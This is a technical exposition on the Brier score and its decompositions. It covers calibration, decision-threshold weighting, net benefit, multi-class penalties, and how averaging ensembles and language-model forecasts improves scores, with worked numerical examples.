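Unlike the Brier score, expected calibration error ignores discrimination and uses absolute rather than squared gaps. A classifier that always predicts the base rate has an expected calibration error of zero, so anyone who chooses classifiers by this measure alone may choose one that does not distinguish between individual cases.

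It also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured it for the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly reported a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into another bin. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing the number of bins can reverse the ranking of two predictors.

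### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method that leaves the analyst nothing to choose. They assume that the event is at least as frequent when the forecast is higher, and use isotonic regression to fit the best curve that never falls. The procedure starts by sorting the cases by forecast and treating each outcome as a frequency of 0 or 1. Wherever a frequency is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and assigns them the average of their outcomes. It repeats this until no frequency is higher than the next. Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin.

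Classifier A's forecasts, from lowest to highest, had the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The only decrease is from the first 1 to the 0 after it, so both are replaced by their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 1. Their Brier score is 0.0833. A's miscalibration is therefore 0.1450 − 0.0833 = 0.0617, and its discrimination is 0.2222 − 0.0833 = 0.1389. For Classifier B, the fitted probabilities are 0 for the three lowest forecasts and 2/3 for the three highest, so its miscalibration is 0.0606 and its discrimination is 0.1111. A is slightly worse calibrated than B on these cases but has the better Brier score because it discriminates better.

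The method is called CORP, for "consistent", "optimally binned", "reproducible" and "pool adjacent violators", the merging procedure. Its terms always add up to the actual score, and the miscalibration and discrimination terms are never negative. When the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.8, the terms equal Murphy's.

The method still has two weaknesses. If the true frequency falls somewhere as the forecast rises, the curve cannot follow it, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that the fit is then suboptimal. The method also fits the curve to the same outcomes it uses to judge the forecasts, so the curve will usually show some miscalibration even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. With six cases, much of the miscalibration it shows is due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to their diagrams to show how far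 the curve could stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

The method was tested on 86 daily rain forecasts from each of four systems for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. The uncertainty component of the Brier score was 0.244.

| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
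| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 weather simulations from a European centre, scored worse than always forecasting the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. It discriminated better than the climatology, a reference forecast based on past weather, but scored badly because it was poorly calibrated. Whenever it forecast a chance of rain between 40% and 81%, the fitted frequency was 48%. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. Replacing the ensemble's forecasts with the fitted frequencies would have lowered its score to 0.200, better than any of the four systems, though the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller.

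### Other proper scores

Siegert's comparison of three scores works for any scoring rule. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that under a proper score neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Each term uses the score's own divergence instead of squared distances. For the logarithmic score this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the example with 100 forecasts gives 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639.

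Two proper scores can rank forecasts differently on discrimination even when both show no miscalibration. Foster and Hart proved that if miscalibration shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score. They also constructed two perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score.

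### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates found a way to split the score that doesn't group the forecasts at all, so it needs no bins. Expanding the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes gives

Brier score = variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much forecasts and outcomes move together. It equals ō(1 − ō) times the gap between the average forecast for events and the average for non-events. In our example those averages are 0.62 and 0.38, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. The forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and their mean equals ō, so the score is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.22.

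Yates considered the covariance central to forecasting skill. The squared difference in means measures what Yates called calibration-in-the-large, which is whether the forecasts are right on average. This is a much weaker test than calibration, because forecasts that are too high in some cases and too low in others can pass it.

The variance of the forecasts is harder to interpret. It adds to the score, so it seems that forecasters should reduce it, but reducing it to zero means giving the same forecast every time, and then the covariance is zero too. Yates advised keeping the variance as low as one's ability to distinguish cases allows. Hebling Vieira instead rearranges the formula into three terms that are never negative. With σ for standard deviation,

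Brier score = (σ of forecasts − σ of outcomes)² + 2 × (σ of forecasts × σ of outcomes − covariance) + (mean forecast − base rate)²

The standard deviations in the example are 0.3 and 0.5, so the terms are 0.04, 0.18 and 0. All three terms would be zero only if every forecast were 0 or 1 and correct, so a perfect forecaster's probabilities vary as much as the outcomes do.

But that is a poor guide for an imperfect forecaster. Moving the forecasts from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0 and 1 would match the two variances exactly but worsen the score from 0.22 to 0.30. Recalibrating them to 0.3 and 0.7 would increase the mismatch in variance from 0.04 to 0.09 but improve the score to 0.21. Murphy's terms are more helpful for deciding what to fix, because they isolate miscalibration, which recalibration can remove.

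### Twenty-one classifiers on thirty tasks

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks with tabular data, and tested five recalibration methods on each classifier. The tasks had between about 500 and 50,000 cases each. The study divided every data set into five parts and tested on each part in turn, which gave 150 tests per classifier. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) then used the results to sort the classifiers by calibration and discrimination.

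The matrix does not use Murphy's terms. Manokhin measured discrimination by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. For calibration, Manokhin used Spiegelhalter's Z, a test of whether the Brier score differs from what correct probabilities would produce by more than chance. It needs no bins but can miss errors that offset each other. Manokhin ranked the classifiers on both measures and split each ranking at the median:

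| | Better calibrated | Worse calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 6 classifiers, including CatBoost and TabICL | 5, including XGBoost and LightGBM |
| Worse discrimination | 5, including logistic regression and the constant base rate | 5, including naive Bayes and nearest neighbours |

Ranking by Murphy's discrimination instead of AUC left 19 of the 21 classifiers in the same group. The constant base rate had the best average rank for calibration, 2.07, and the worst for discrimination, 20.53.

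CatBoost and XGBoost both build their forecasts from many decision trees, but XGBoost failed 96.7% of its calibration tests and CatBoost failed 40%. Recalibrating XGBoost with Venn–Abers, a method based on isotonic regression, lowered its Brier score by 5.0% on average. Venn–Abers also improved CatBoost's calibration but raised its Brier score by 2.2%, and the score improved in only 18% of tests. Manokhin concludes that recalibration adds noise to a classifier that is already well calibrated, but that may be only part of the reason. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that the recalibrated classifiers also had less training data, because the researchers held some back to fit the recalibration curve.

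Across all 21 classifiers, Venn–Abers lowered the Brier score by 4.1% on average, and beta calibration, which fits a flexible S-shaped curve, lowered it by 3.9%. Venn–Abers improved the score in only 54% of tests and beta calibration in only 58%, so much of the average improvement comes from large gains for badly calibrated classifiers. Manokhin advises choosing a classifier for its discrimination and then correcting its calibration if necessary. The results support this advice for XGBoost, but they are also a reason to check the Brier score before and after the correction.

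### When better calibration makes forecasts worse

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a finding about image classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas reported in 2022 that one version of histogram binning greatly reduced calibration error. Histogram binning replaces every forecast in a bin with the frequency observed there. With several classes, people usually bin each class separately and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one, but Gupta and Ramdas recommended leaving out the rescaling.

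Resin took their predictions from seven neural networks and used CORP to split the Brier score for each class separately. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. The scores are per class and multiplied by 100, and the uncertainty on this scale is 9.

| Recalibration | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
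| Histogram binning, not rescaled | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 1.237 | 0.070 | 7.833 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.770 | 0.047 | 8.277 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning without rescaling reduced miscalibration by six-sevenths, but the loss of discrimination was about twenty times as large as this improvement, and the Brier score more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Gupta and Ramdas had not reported accuracy or a proper score, either of which would have revealed the damage. Smoothed isotonic regression joins the flat stretches of the curve with sloping lines, so that different forecasts stay different. It gave the best Brier score on both image datasets.

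Seven networks and two sets of pictures are a small sample, but the same pattern appears in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. Methods based on bins did well on expected calibration error but often worsened the Brier score, while smooth curves did better overall. *CalArena* ranks the methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Recalibration cannot add discrimination, so if it lowers the expected score, it must have reduced miscalibration by more than any discrimination it lost.

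## The Brier score as an average over decision costs

People usually want a probability because they have to decide something, such as whether to salt a road or order a biopsy. The Brier score is twice the average loss of people who act on the forecasts, provided their costs vary in a particular way, even though its formula has no term for decisions or their costs.

### From decisions to squared errors

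Suppose a user acts when the forecast is above a threshold t. A false alarm (acting when the event does not happen) costs t, a miss (failing to act when it does) costs 1 − t, and correct decisions cost nothing. A miss is therefore 19 times as bad as a false alarm for a user with a threshold of 0.05, and equally bad for a user with a threshold of 0.5.

The costs are written in terms of t because t is the best threshold for someone with those costs. If the event has probability q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)t and not acting has an expected cost of q(1 − t). The expected cost of acting is therefore t − q higher, so acting is better whenever q is above t.

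Now take a single forecast, p, and many users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the users with thresholds above p miss it. If it does not happen, the users with thresholds below p have a false alarm. Their average losses are

if the event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

if it does not: ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2

The loss averaged evenly over all thresholds is half the squared error, whether or not the event happens, so the Brier score is twice this average. For example, if the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens, users with thresholds above 0.7 lose 0.15 on average. They make up 30% of all users, so the average loss over all users is 0.045, and twice this is 0.09, the squared error.

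Other proper scores average the same losses with different weights. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, gave the general form,

score = ∫₀¹ (loss at threshold t) × w(t) dt

where the weight w(t) is never negative. It covers every proper score that gives 0 to a certain and correct forecast. Flores and colleagues trace the integral to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, but credit Schervish with recognising it as an average over decisions. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01. The error rate puts all its weight on one half. According to Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, a score is strictly proper only if its weight is positive almost everywhere, which is why accuracy falls short.

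David Hand showed in 2009 that AUC also fits this form when the classifier is calibrated. But its weights come from the classifier's own forecasts, so comparing two classifiers by AUC can mean judging each by the losses of a different set of users.

### Brier curves

An average can hide large differences between users. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, therefore plotted the loss at every threshold. They doubled the costs, so the area under the curve is exactly the Brier score. (Zhu and colleagues halve the score instead. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two in their main text, although the proof in their appendix includes it.)

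One example has ten cases, four of them events. Classifiers A and B have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.244 and 0.240. At a threshold of 0.3, A has a loss of 0.24 and B has a loss of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.75, A's loss is 0.40 and B's is 0.10. Although A has the slightly worse Brier score, it is better for most users with thresholds between 0.1 and two thirds. B is better for all users with higher thresholds.

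An older tool, the cost curve, shows the loss a user would have had with the best possible cut-off for each pair of costs. Nobody knows that cut-off until the outcomes are known, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider cost curves too optimistic. A Brier curve shows the loss when users treat the forecasts as correct probabilities, and the gap between the two curves shows which users incur extra loss from poor calibration. For a naive Bayes classifier tested on voting data, most of this extra loss fell on users with thresholds below 0.5. Isotonic regression is equivalent to finding the best cut-offs, so the area between the curves equals CORP's miscalibration term.

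### Known and unknown costs

The Brier score suits someone judging forecasts without knowing what people will use them for. A weather service, for example, publishes one chance of rain for farmers, builders and people planning picnics. Costs can also vary among people facing the same decision. Zhu and colleagues describe cancer patients considering aggressive surgery. Younger patients might reasonably choose it at a 10% risk of progression, and older ones only at 20%. At a predicted risk of 15%, surgery would then make sense for a younger patient but not for an older one.

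Someone who knows the costs needs only the loss at one threshold. If that threshold is 0.1, changing a forecast from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change the decision, but it can change the Brier score a lot. The score also puts half its weight on thresholds above 0.5, which are appropriate only when a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few doctors would think so when deciding whether to give a safe antibiotic for a dangerous infection.

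### Net benefit and the clinical objection

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, based their objection on cases such as a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. One test detects 95% of the patients with spread but wrongly flags half of those without it. Another detects 50% and wrongly flags 5%. Doctors should choose the first test.

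To compare tests, Assel and colleagues used net benefit, which is

share of all patients correctly treated − share needlessly treated × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) converts needless treatments into the same units as correct ones. At a threshold of 0.05, one correct treatment offsets 19 needless ones.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 0.05 | Net benefit at 0.1 | Net benefit at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
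| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive test, and even treating nobody scores better than using the sensitive test. These scores treat each test result as a forecast of 0 or 1, which heavily penalizes a test with many false positives. Assel and colleagues also replaced each result with the frequency of spread among patients with that result. This brought the scores closer together, at 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, but the order stayed the same.

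The threshold integral explains the disagreement. With forecasts of 0 and 1, the sensitive test has the lower loss at every threshold below 0.2, and the specific test has the lower loss at every threshold above it. The upper range is four times as wide, and the Brier score counts all of it, although no doctor in this example would have a threshold there. The formula of Zhu and colleagues makes the connection exact:

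loss at t = (1 − t) × (base rate − net benefit at t)

At any given threshold, ranking tests by net benefit is the same as ranking them by their height on the Brier curve. Net benefit measures how useful a test is to people with known costs, whereas the Brier score measures how good the probabilities are across all possible costs. Assel and colleagues accept this distinction and say they use Brier scores themselves early in developing a model. They rightly object to using the score to choose a test for the clinic.

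Only errors that put a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold lower net benefit, although Assel and colleagues write that any gap between the true and predicted probabilities does. Zhu and colleagues simulated a calibrated model and then exaggerated its forecasts by moving each one away from 0.3. Both versions had a net benefit of 0.384 at a threshold of 0.3, but exaggerating cut the Brier skill score from 0.372 to 0.289. Patients who have other thresholds, or who just want to know their risk, would be worse off with the exaggerated forecasts. Hoessly recommends reporting net benefit, or a decision curve that plots it against the threshold, alongside the Brier score.

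### Rare events

Rare events raise a similar problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01. One forecaster says 0.001, which is too low by a factor of ten, and another says 0.02, which is too high by a factor of two. The table shows how much each error raises the expected score above that of a forecast of 0.01.

| | Forecast of 0.001 | Forecast of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.0001 |
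| Excess logarithmic score | 0.0141 | 0.0031 |
| Thresholds of the users it misleads | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| How many false alarms equal one miss for them | 999 to 99 | 99 to 49 |

The Brier score depends only on the distance from the true probability, so the forecast of 0.001 scores slightly better than the forecast of 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, 0.02 does much better. Each forecast leads to wrong decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between it and the true probability, and these two ranges are almost equally wide. But the logarithmic score gives more weight to very low thresholds, used by people for whom a miss would be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

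Whether this matters depends on the user's threshold. For someone with a threshold of 0.005, a miss costs as much as 199 false alarms. The expected cost is 0.99 false alarms if they act and 1.99 if they don't, so believing the forecast of 0.001 roughly doubles it. Someone with a threshold of 0.015 should not act, but would do so if they believed the forecast of 0.02. For anyone with a threshold above 0.02 or below 0.001, the two forecasts lead to the same decision. The Brier score should worry only those users here who would take precautions against a risk well below 1%, such as engineers guarding against a dam failure.

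The Brier score also makes it hard to tell such forecasts apart on real outcomes. The expected difference in Brier score would reach twice its standard error after about 158,000 independent cases, compared with about 3,000 for the logarithmic score.

### Weighting the thresholds

A user who knows roughly where the relevant thresholds lie can give them more weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the weights from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For example, Beta(2, 8) peaks at a threshold of 1/8, which corresponds to a miss being seven times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(3, 15) peaks at the same threshold but is narrower. To choose a curve, researchers could show doctors a set of patients with their estimated risks, ask which ones they would treat, and infer the thresholds from the answers. The weighted score remains strictly proper because these curves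 are positive everywhere between 0 and 1.

In one simulation, two calibrated models had the same AUC and the same Brier score. With a Beta(2, 5) weighting, which puts more weight on low thresholds, their scores were 0.096 and 0.073, so the model with the lower score was better for users who were most concerned about false negatives.

Giving more weight to squared errors on events is not a safe substitute for giving more weight to low thresholds. Zhu and colleagues object that such event weights are hard to interpret. The weights also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. If errors on events count nine times as much as errors on non-events, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.5.

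Flores and colleagues propose a simpler method that requires only the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b. The user raises forecasts below a to a and lowers forecasts above b to b. The user then computes the Brier score, subtracts the score the outcomes would get as forecasts after the same adjustment, and divides by b − a. The result is twice the average loss over thresholds from a to b. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for any two forecasts that are both below a or both above b.

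Guidelines for preventing breast cancer recommend the drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. One test compared three ordinary models of breast-cancer risk with a version of XGBoost modified to focus on decisions at the 2% threshold. The modified model had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the others. When scored only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it did best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. The test used one data set and a model built for that range, so it shows that a ranking can reverse but not how often that happens.

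In the rare-event example, which forecast does better depends on the range of thresholds. If all thresholds lie between 0.001 and 0.01, the forecast of 0.02 causes no excess loss. If they are spread evenly from 0.005 to 0.02, the forecast of 0.02 causes four times as much excess loss as the forecast of 0.001. Switching to the logarithmic score therefore doesn't remove the need to find out the users' costs.

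### When the most likely class is wrong

Another complaint is that, with three or more classes, the Brier score can rate a forecast better even though it gives a wrong class the highest probability. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) compares an even forecast of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 with a two-way forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 when the second class occurs. Only the even forecast gives that class the highest probability, but its Brier score on the original scale is worse, at 0.653 against 0.520. The logarithmic score also favours the two-way forecast.

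Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a forecast that gives the right class the highest probability should always score better than one that gives it to a wrong class. They call scores with this property "superior" and obtain it by adding a penalty whenever the top class is wrong. With c classes, the penalty is (c − 1)/c for the Brier score and ln c for the logarithmic score. In the example, the penalty raises the two-way forecast's Brier score to 1.187. They report that selecting models by the penalised scores gave better F1 scores. F1 is computed from labels and combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are right.

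Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, later showed that a much smaller penalty is enough. With the right class on top, the worst Brier score is (c − 1)/c, from a forecast that gives every class the same probability. With the wrong class on top, the score can be as low as one half, when the forecast divides its probability almost equally between the right class and one other. Any penalty larger than the difference, (c − 2)/(2c), gives every right answer a better score than every wrong one. With three classes this difference is 1/6, a quarter of the published penalty. With two classes it is zero, because a forecast with the right class on top gives that class a higher probability than a forecast with the wrong class on top does, and so already has the better score.

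Ahmadian also found that the software behind the 2024 experiments divided the Brier score by the number of classes but did not divide the penalty. With 13 classes, this was equivalent to a penalty of 12 on Brier's scale instead of 0.92, so the score depended mostly on the number of errors. The number of errors and F1 both depend only on labels, so it is not surprising that the score tracked F1.

Whether the penalised Brier score is strictly proper depends on how it treats ties. If a fixed rule picks one class from each tie, the penalty is a multiple of the error rate, which is proper, so adding it to the Brier score keeps the total strictly proper. The 2024 software instead counted a tie as correct if the true class was among those tied, so a forecaster could avoid the penalty entirely by giving every class the same probability. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this uniform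 forecast gets a better expected score under the published penalty (0.667) than an honest report (0.953). Trained networks rarely produce exact ties, so the flaw probably had little effect on the experiments.

A new experiment with image classifiers did not settle whether the ordering itself is useful. With ten classes, larger penalties tended to select models with better F1, but the differences could have been due to chance, and the pattern did not appear with 47 classes. Also, the comparison meant to isolate the effect of the ordering already had that ordering built in.

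The original example does not show a fault in the Brier score. The two-way forecast gave the second class, which occurred, a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.34, and it correctly ruled out the third class. The even forecast did better only on the first class, to which it gave 0.33 instead of 0.51. Someone who had to prepare for the second class if its probability exceeded 0.4 would have done better with the two-way forecast.

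The complaint makes sense for a user who must name one class and for whom all mistakes are equally bad. That user can look at the error rate directly. Adding a penalty to the Brier score combines the two aims, and with two classes it amounts to putting extra weight on the threshold of one half. The penalty also makes the score jump when a forecast changes from 0.49 to 0.51, even though the two probabilities are almost the same.

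## Averaging the probabilities

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. If Classifier A gives an event 0.9 and Classifier B gives it 0.6, the combined forecast is 0.75. Statisticians call this a linear pool. Its general form is

p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where p₁ to pₘ are the forecasts of the m members, and the weights are never negative and sum to one. Weights of 1/m give the plain average, and choosing unequal weights is a separate problem. With three or more classes, the pool averages the probabilities class by class. Forecasts of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which again sum to one. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone and describe it as the standard way to combine probabilistic forecasts.

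### The ambiguity decomposition

The Brier score of an average is never worse than the average of its members' scores, and the difference between the two is a measure of how much the members disagree. To see why, take one case with outcome y and split each member's error into two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)²

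Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(p̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σᵢ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the members' mean squared disagreement with their average. The equation holds for every case, so it also holds for the Brier score over any number of cases. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it for neural networks in 1995 and called the disagreement "ambiguity". Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, dates the result for squared error to 1983 or earlier. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for unequal weights. With many classes, each term is summed over the classes.

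The table applies the equation to A and B on the six cases.

| Case | Outcome | Average forecast | Members' mean squared error | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0850 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0650 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0850 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
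| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5650 | 0.0025 | 0.5625 |
| Mean | | | 0.1583 | 0.0117 | 0.1467 |

The disagreement column depends only on the forecasts, so it can be used to calculate, before any outcome is known, exactly how much better the averaged forecast will score than the classifiers do on average. In case 6 both classifiers made nearly the same mistake, so averaging hardly helped.

### The average can lose to its best member

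The average scored 0.1467, which is better than the members' mean score of 0.1583 but slightly worse than A's 0.1450. The improvement over the mean equals the members' disagreement, which for two members is a quarter of the mean squared gap between their forecasts. The average therefore beats the better member only if the members' scores differ by less than half the mean squared gap. Here they differ by 0.0267, and half the mean squared gap is 0.0233.

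If the event had happened in case 6, the disagreement would still have been 0.0117, but the average would have scored 0.0633, better than both A's 0.0783 and B's 0.0717.

On a single case, the average of two forecasts can never score better than both. The outcome is 0 or 1, so it never lies between the two forecasts, and one of them is always at least as close to it as the average is. The average can score better than both only over multiple cases, and only if each forecast is closer in some of them. A was closer in cases 1, 3, 5 and 6, and B was closer in cases 2 and 4.

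The average scored slightly worse than A, but this matters less because nobody knew beforehand that A would be the better of the two classifiers. Picking one of them at random would have given an expected score of 0.1583.

### Copies add nothing

If B were a copy of A, the disagreement would be zero and the average would score exactly what A scores. Near-copies add little. Suppose m members have equal scores and the mean squared gap between any two of them is d. Then

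disagreement = d(m − 1)/(2m)

The improvement is d/4 for two members, 0.4d for five and 0.45d for ten, and it never exceeds d/2. Five members therefore provide four-fifths of the improvement possible with an unlimited number of similar members.

Adding a copy of a classifier to a mixed pool changes the average by giving that classifier more weight. Adding a second copy of A to a pool of A and B would improve the average's score from 0.1467 to 0.1435, while a second copy of B would worsen it to 0.1524. Someone who averages five versions of one model with a single version of another gives the first model five-sixths of the weight, perhaps without meaning to.

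Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five language models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, and tried all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Replacing it lowered the result by about 1.7 points on a rescaled logarithmic score, on which a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, without confidence intervals,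 so its exact makeup may be partly luck.

### Why the guarantee needs convexity

Allen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for any score that is convex in the forecast. For a fixed outcome, the graph of such a score never rises above the line segment joining two of its points. At the average of two forecasts, the height of the segment is the average of their scores, so the score of the average forecast is no higher than that. The Brier score is convex because its graph is a parabola that opens upward.

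The logarithmic score is also convex, so averaging improves it too, but the size of the improvement depends on the outcome. In case 1, averaging 0.9 and 0.6 improves on the members' mean logarithmic score by 0.020 if the event happens and by 0.223 if it does not. The Brier score improves by 0.0225 either way. Krüger proves that the improvement is independent of the outcome for kernel scores, a family that includes the Brier score but not the logarithmic score.

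Being proper is not enough. Every proper score comes from a convex curve, as an earlier section explained, but that curve shows an honest forecaster's expected reward for each true probability. It does not show the score of each forecast for a fixed outcome. The spherical score is strictly proper but not convex in the forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) defines it as minus the probability given to what happened, divided by the length of the forecast vector. For a yes-or-no event that happens, it is

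−p/√(p² + (1 − p)²)

Suppose two members forecast 0 and 0.4 and the event happens. Their spherical scores, where lower is better, are 0 and −0.555, with a mean of −0.277. The average forecast, 0.2, scores worse, at −0.243. If the event does not happen, the average forecast scores 0.054 better than the members' mean. Averaging these two forecasts therefore worsens the expected spherical score whenever the event's true probability is above about 0.61.

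For the Brier score, the plain average also gives the largest improvement that can be guaranteed without knowing the outcome. Any higher forecast would score worse if the event did not happen, and any lower one would score worse if it did. Krüger credits Neyman and Roughgarden with the general result, which matches each proper score to its own way of averaging, such as the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score.

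### How ensembles create disagreement

Training the same algorithm twice on the same data may produce two identical models, and averaging them would be useless. Ensemble methods are therefore designed to produce models that differ.

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each member on a different random sample drawn with replacement from the training cases. Each sample is as large as the original data set, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Bagging works best with methods whose results change a lot when the data change a little, such as decision trees.

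A random forest, which Breiman introduced in 2001, adds a second source of variation. Each time a tree divides its cases in two, the feature it uses must come from a random subset of the features. Otherwise, one very informative feature might dominate every tree. The restriction makes individual trees somewhat worse, but also less alike.

Decision trees show the effect of averaging clearly because a fully grown tree usually gives a probability of 0 or 1. If 70 of 100 trees give an event a probability of 1 and the other 30 give it 0, the forest's forecast is 0.7. If the event happens, the trees' squared errors average 0.30, while the forest's squared error is 0.09. The difference of 0.21 is the disagreement among the trees, measured as the variance of their probabilities.

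Neural networks trained on identical data can differ because training starts from random weights and usually presents the cases in random order. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the ambiguity decomposition is equivalent to the standard bias–variance decomposition, which separates a training method's error into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. Averaging reduces the part that varies but cannot remove a mistake that every run makes.

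Networks may disagree more on data unlike their training data. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, derives the many-class version of the identity and predicts that averaging will help more on such data if disagreement increases. But the members' errors may also grow, and then the average can get worse even as its advantage over them increases.

### Measured gains

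Evidence for averaging is older than these methods. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1982 competition on 1,001 time series in which the simple average outperformed the individual methods. Those forecasts were of quantities rather than probabilities, but recent tests with language models measure the gain in Brier score directly.

Two papers each averaged repeated runs of a single system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news before it forecasts. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did the same with GPT-5.1 and a search tool. They used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from data sets, all published after the model's training data ended, and gave the two groups equal weight.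 Averaging ten runs lowered the score by 6.6%.

The other tests averaged the probabilities from different models. *ForecastGym* (2026) combined four models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined fifteen on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Those fifteen ranged from small models that run on a personal computer to the leading commercial ones.

| Test | Typical member | Best member | Average |
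|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, ten runs | 0.1182 | | 0.1140 |
| Yuan and colleagues, ten runs | 0.1517 | | 0.1417 |
| *ForecastGym*, four models | | 0.217 | 0.219 |
| Douven, fifteen models | 0.342 | 0.273 | 0.266 |

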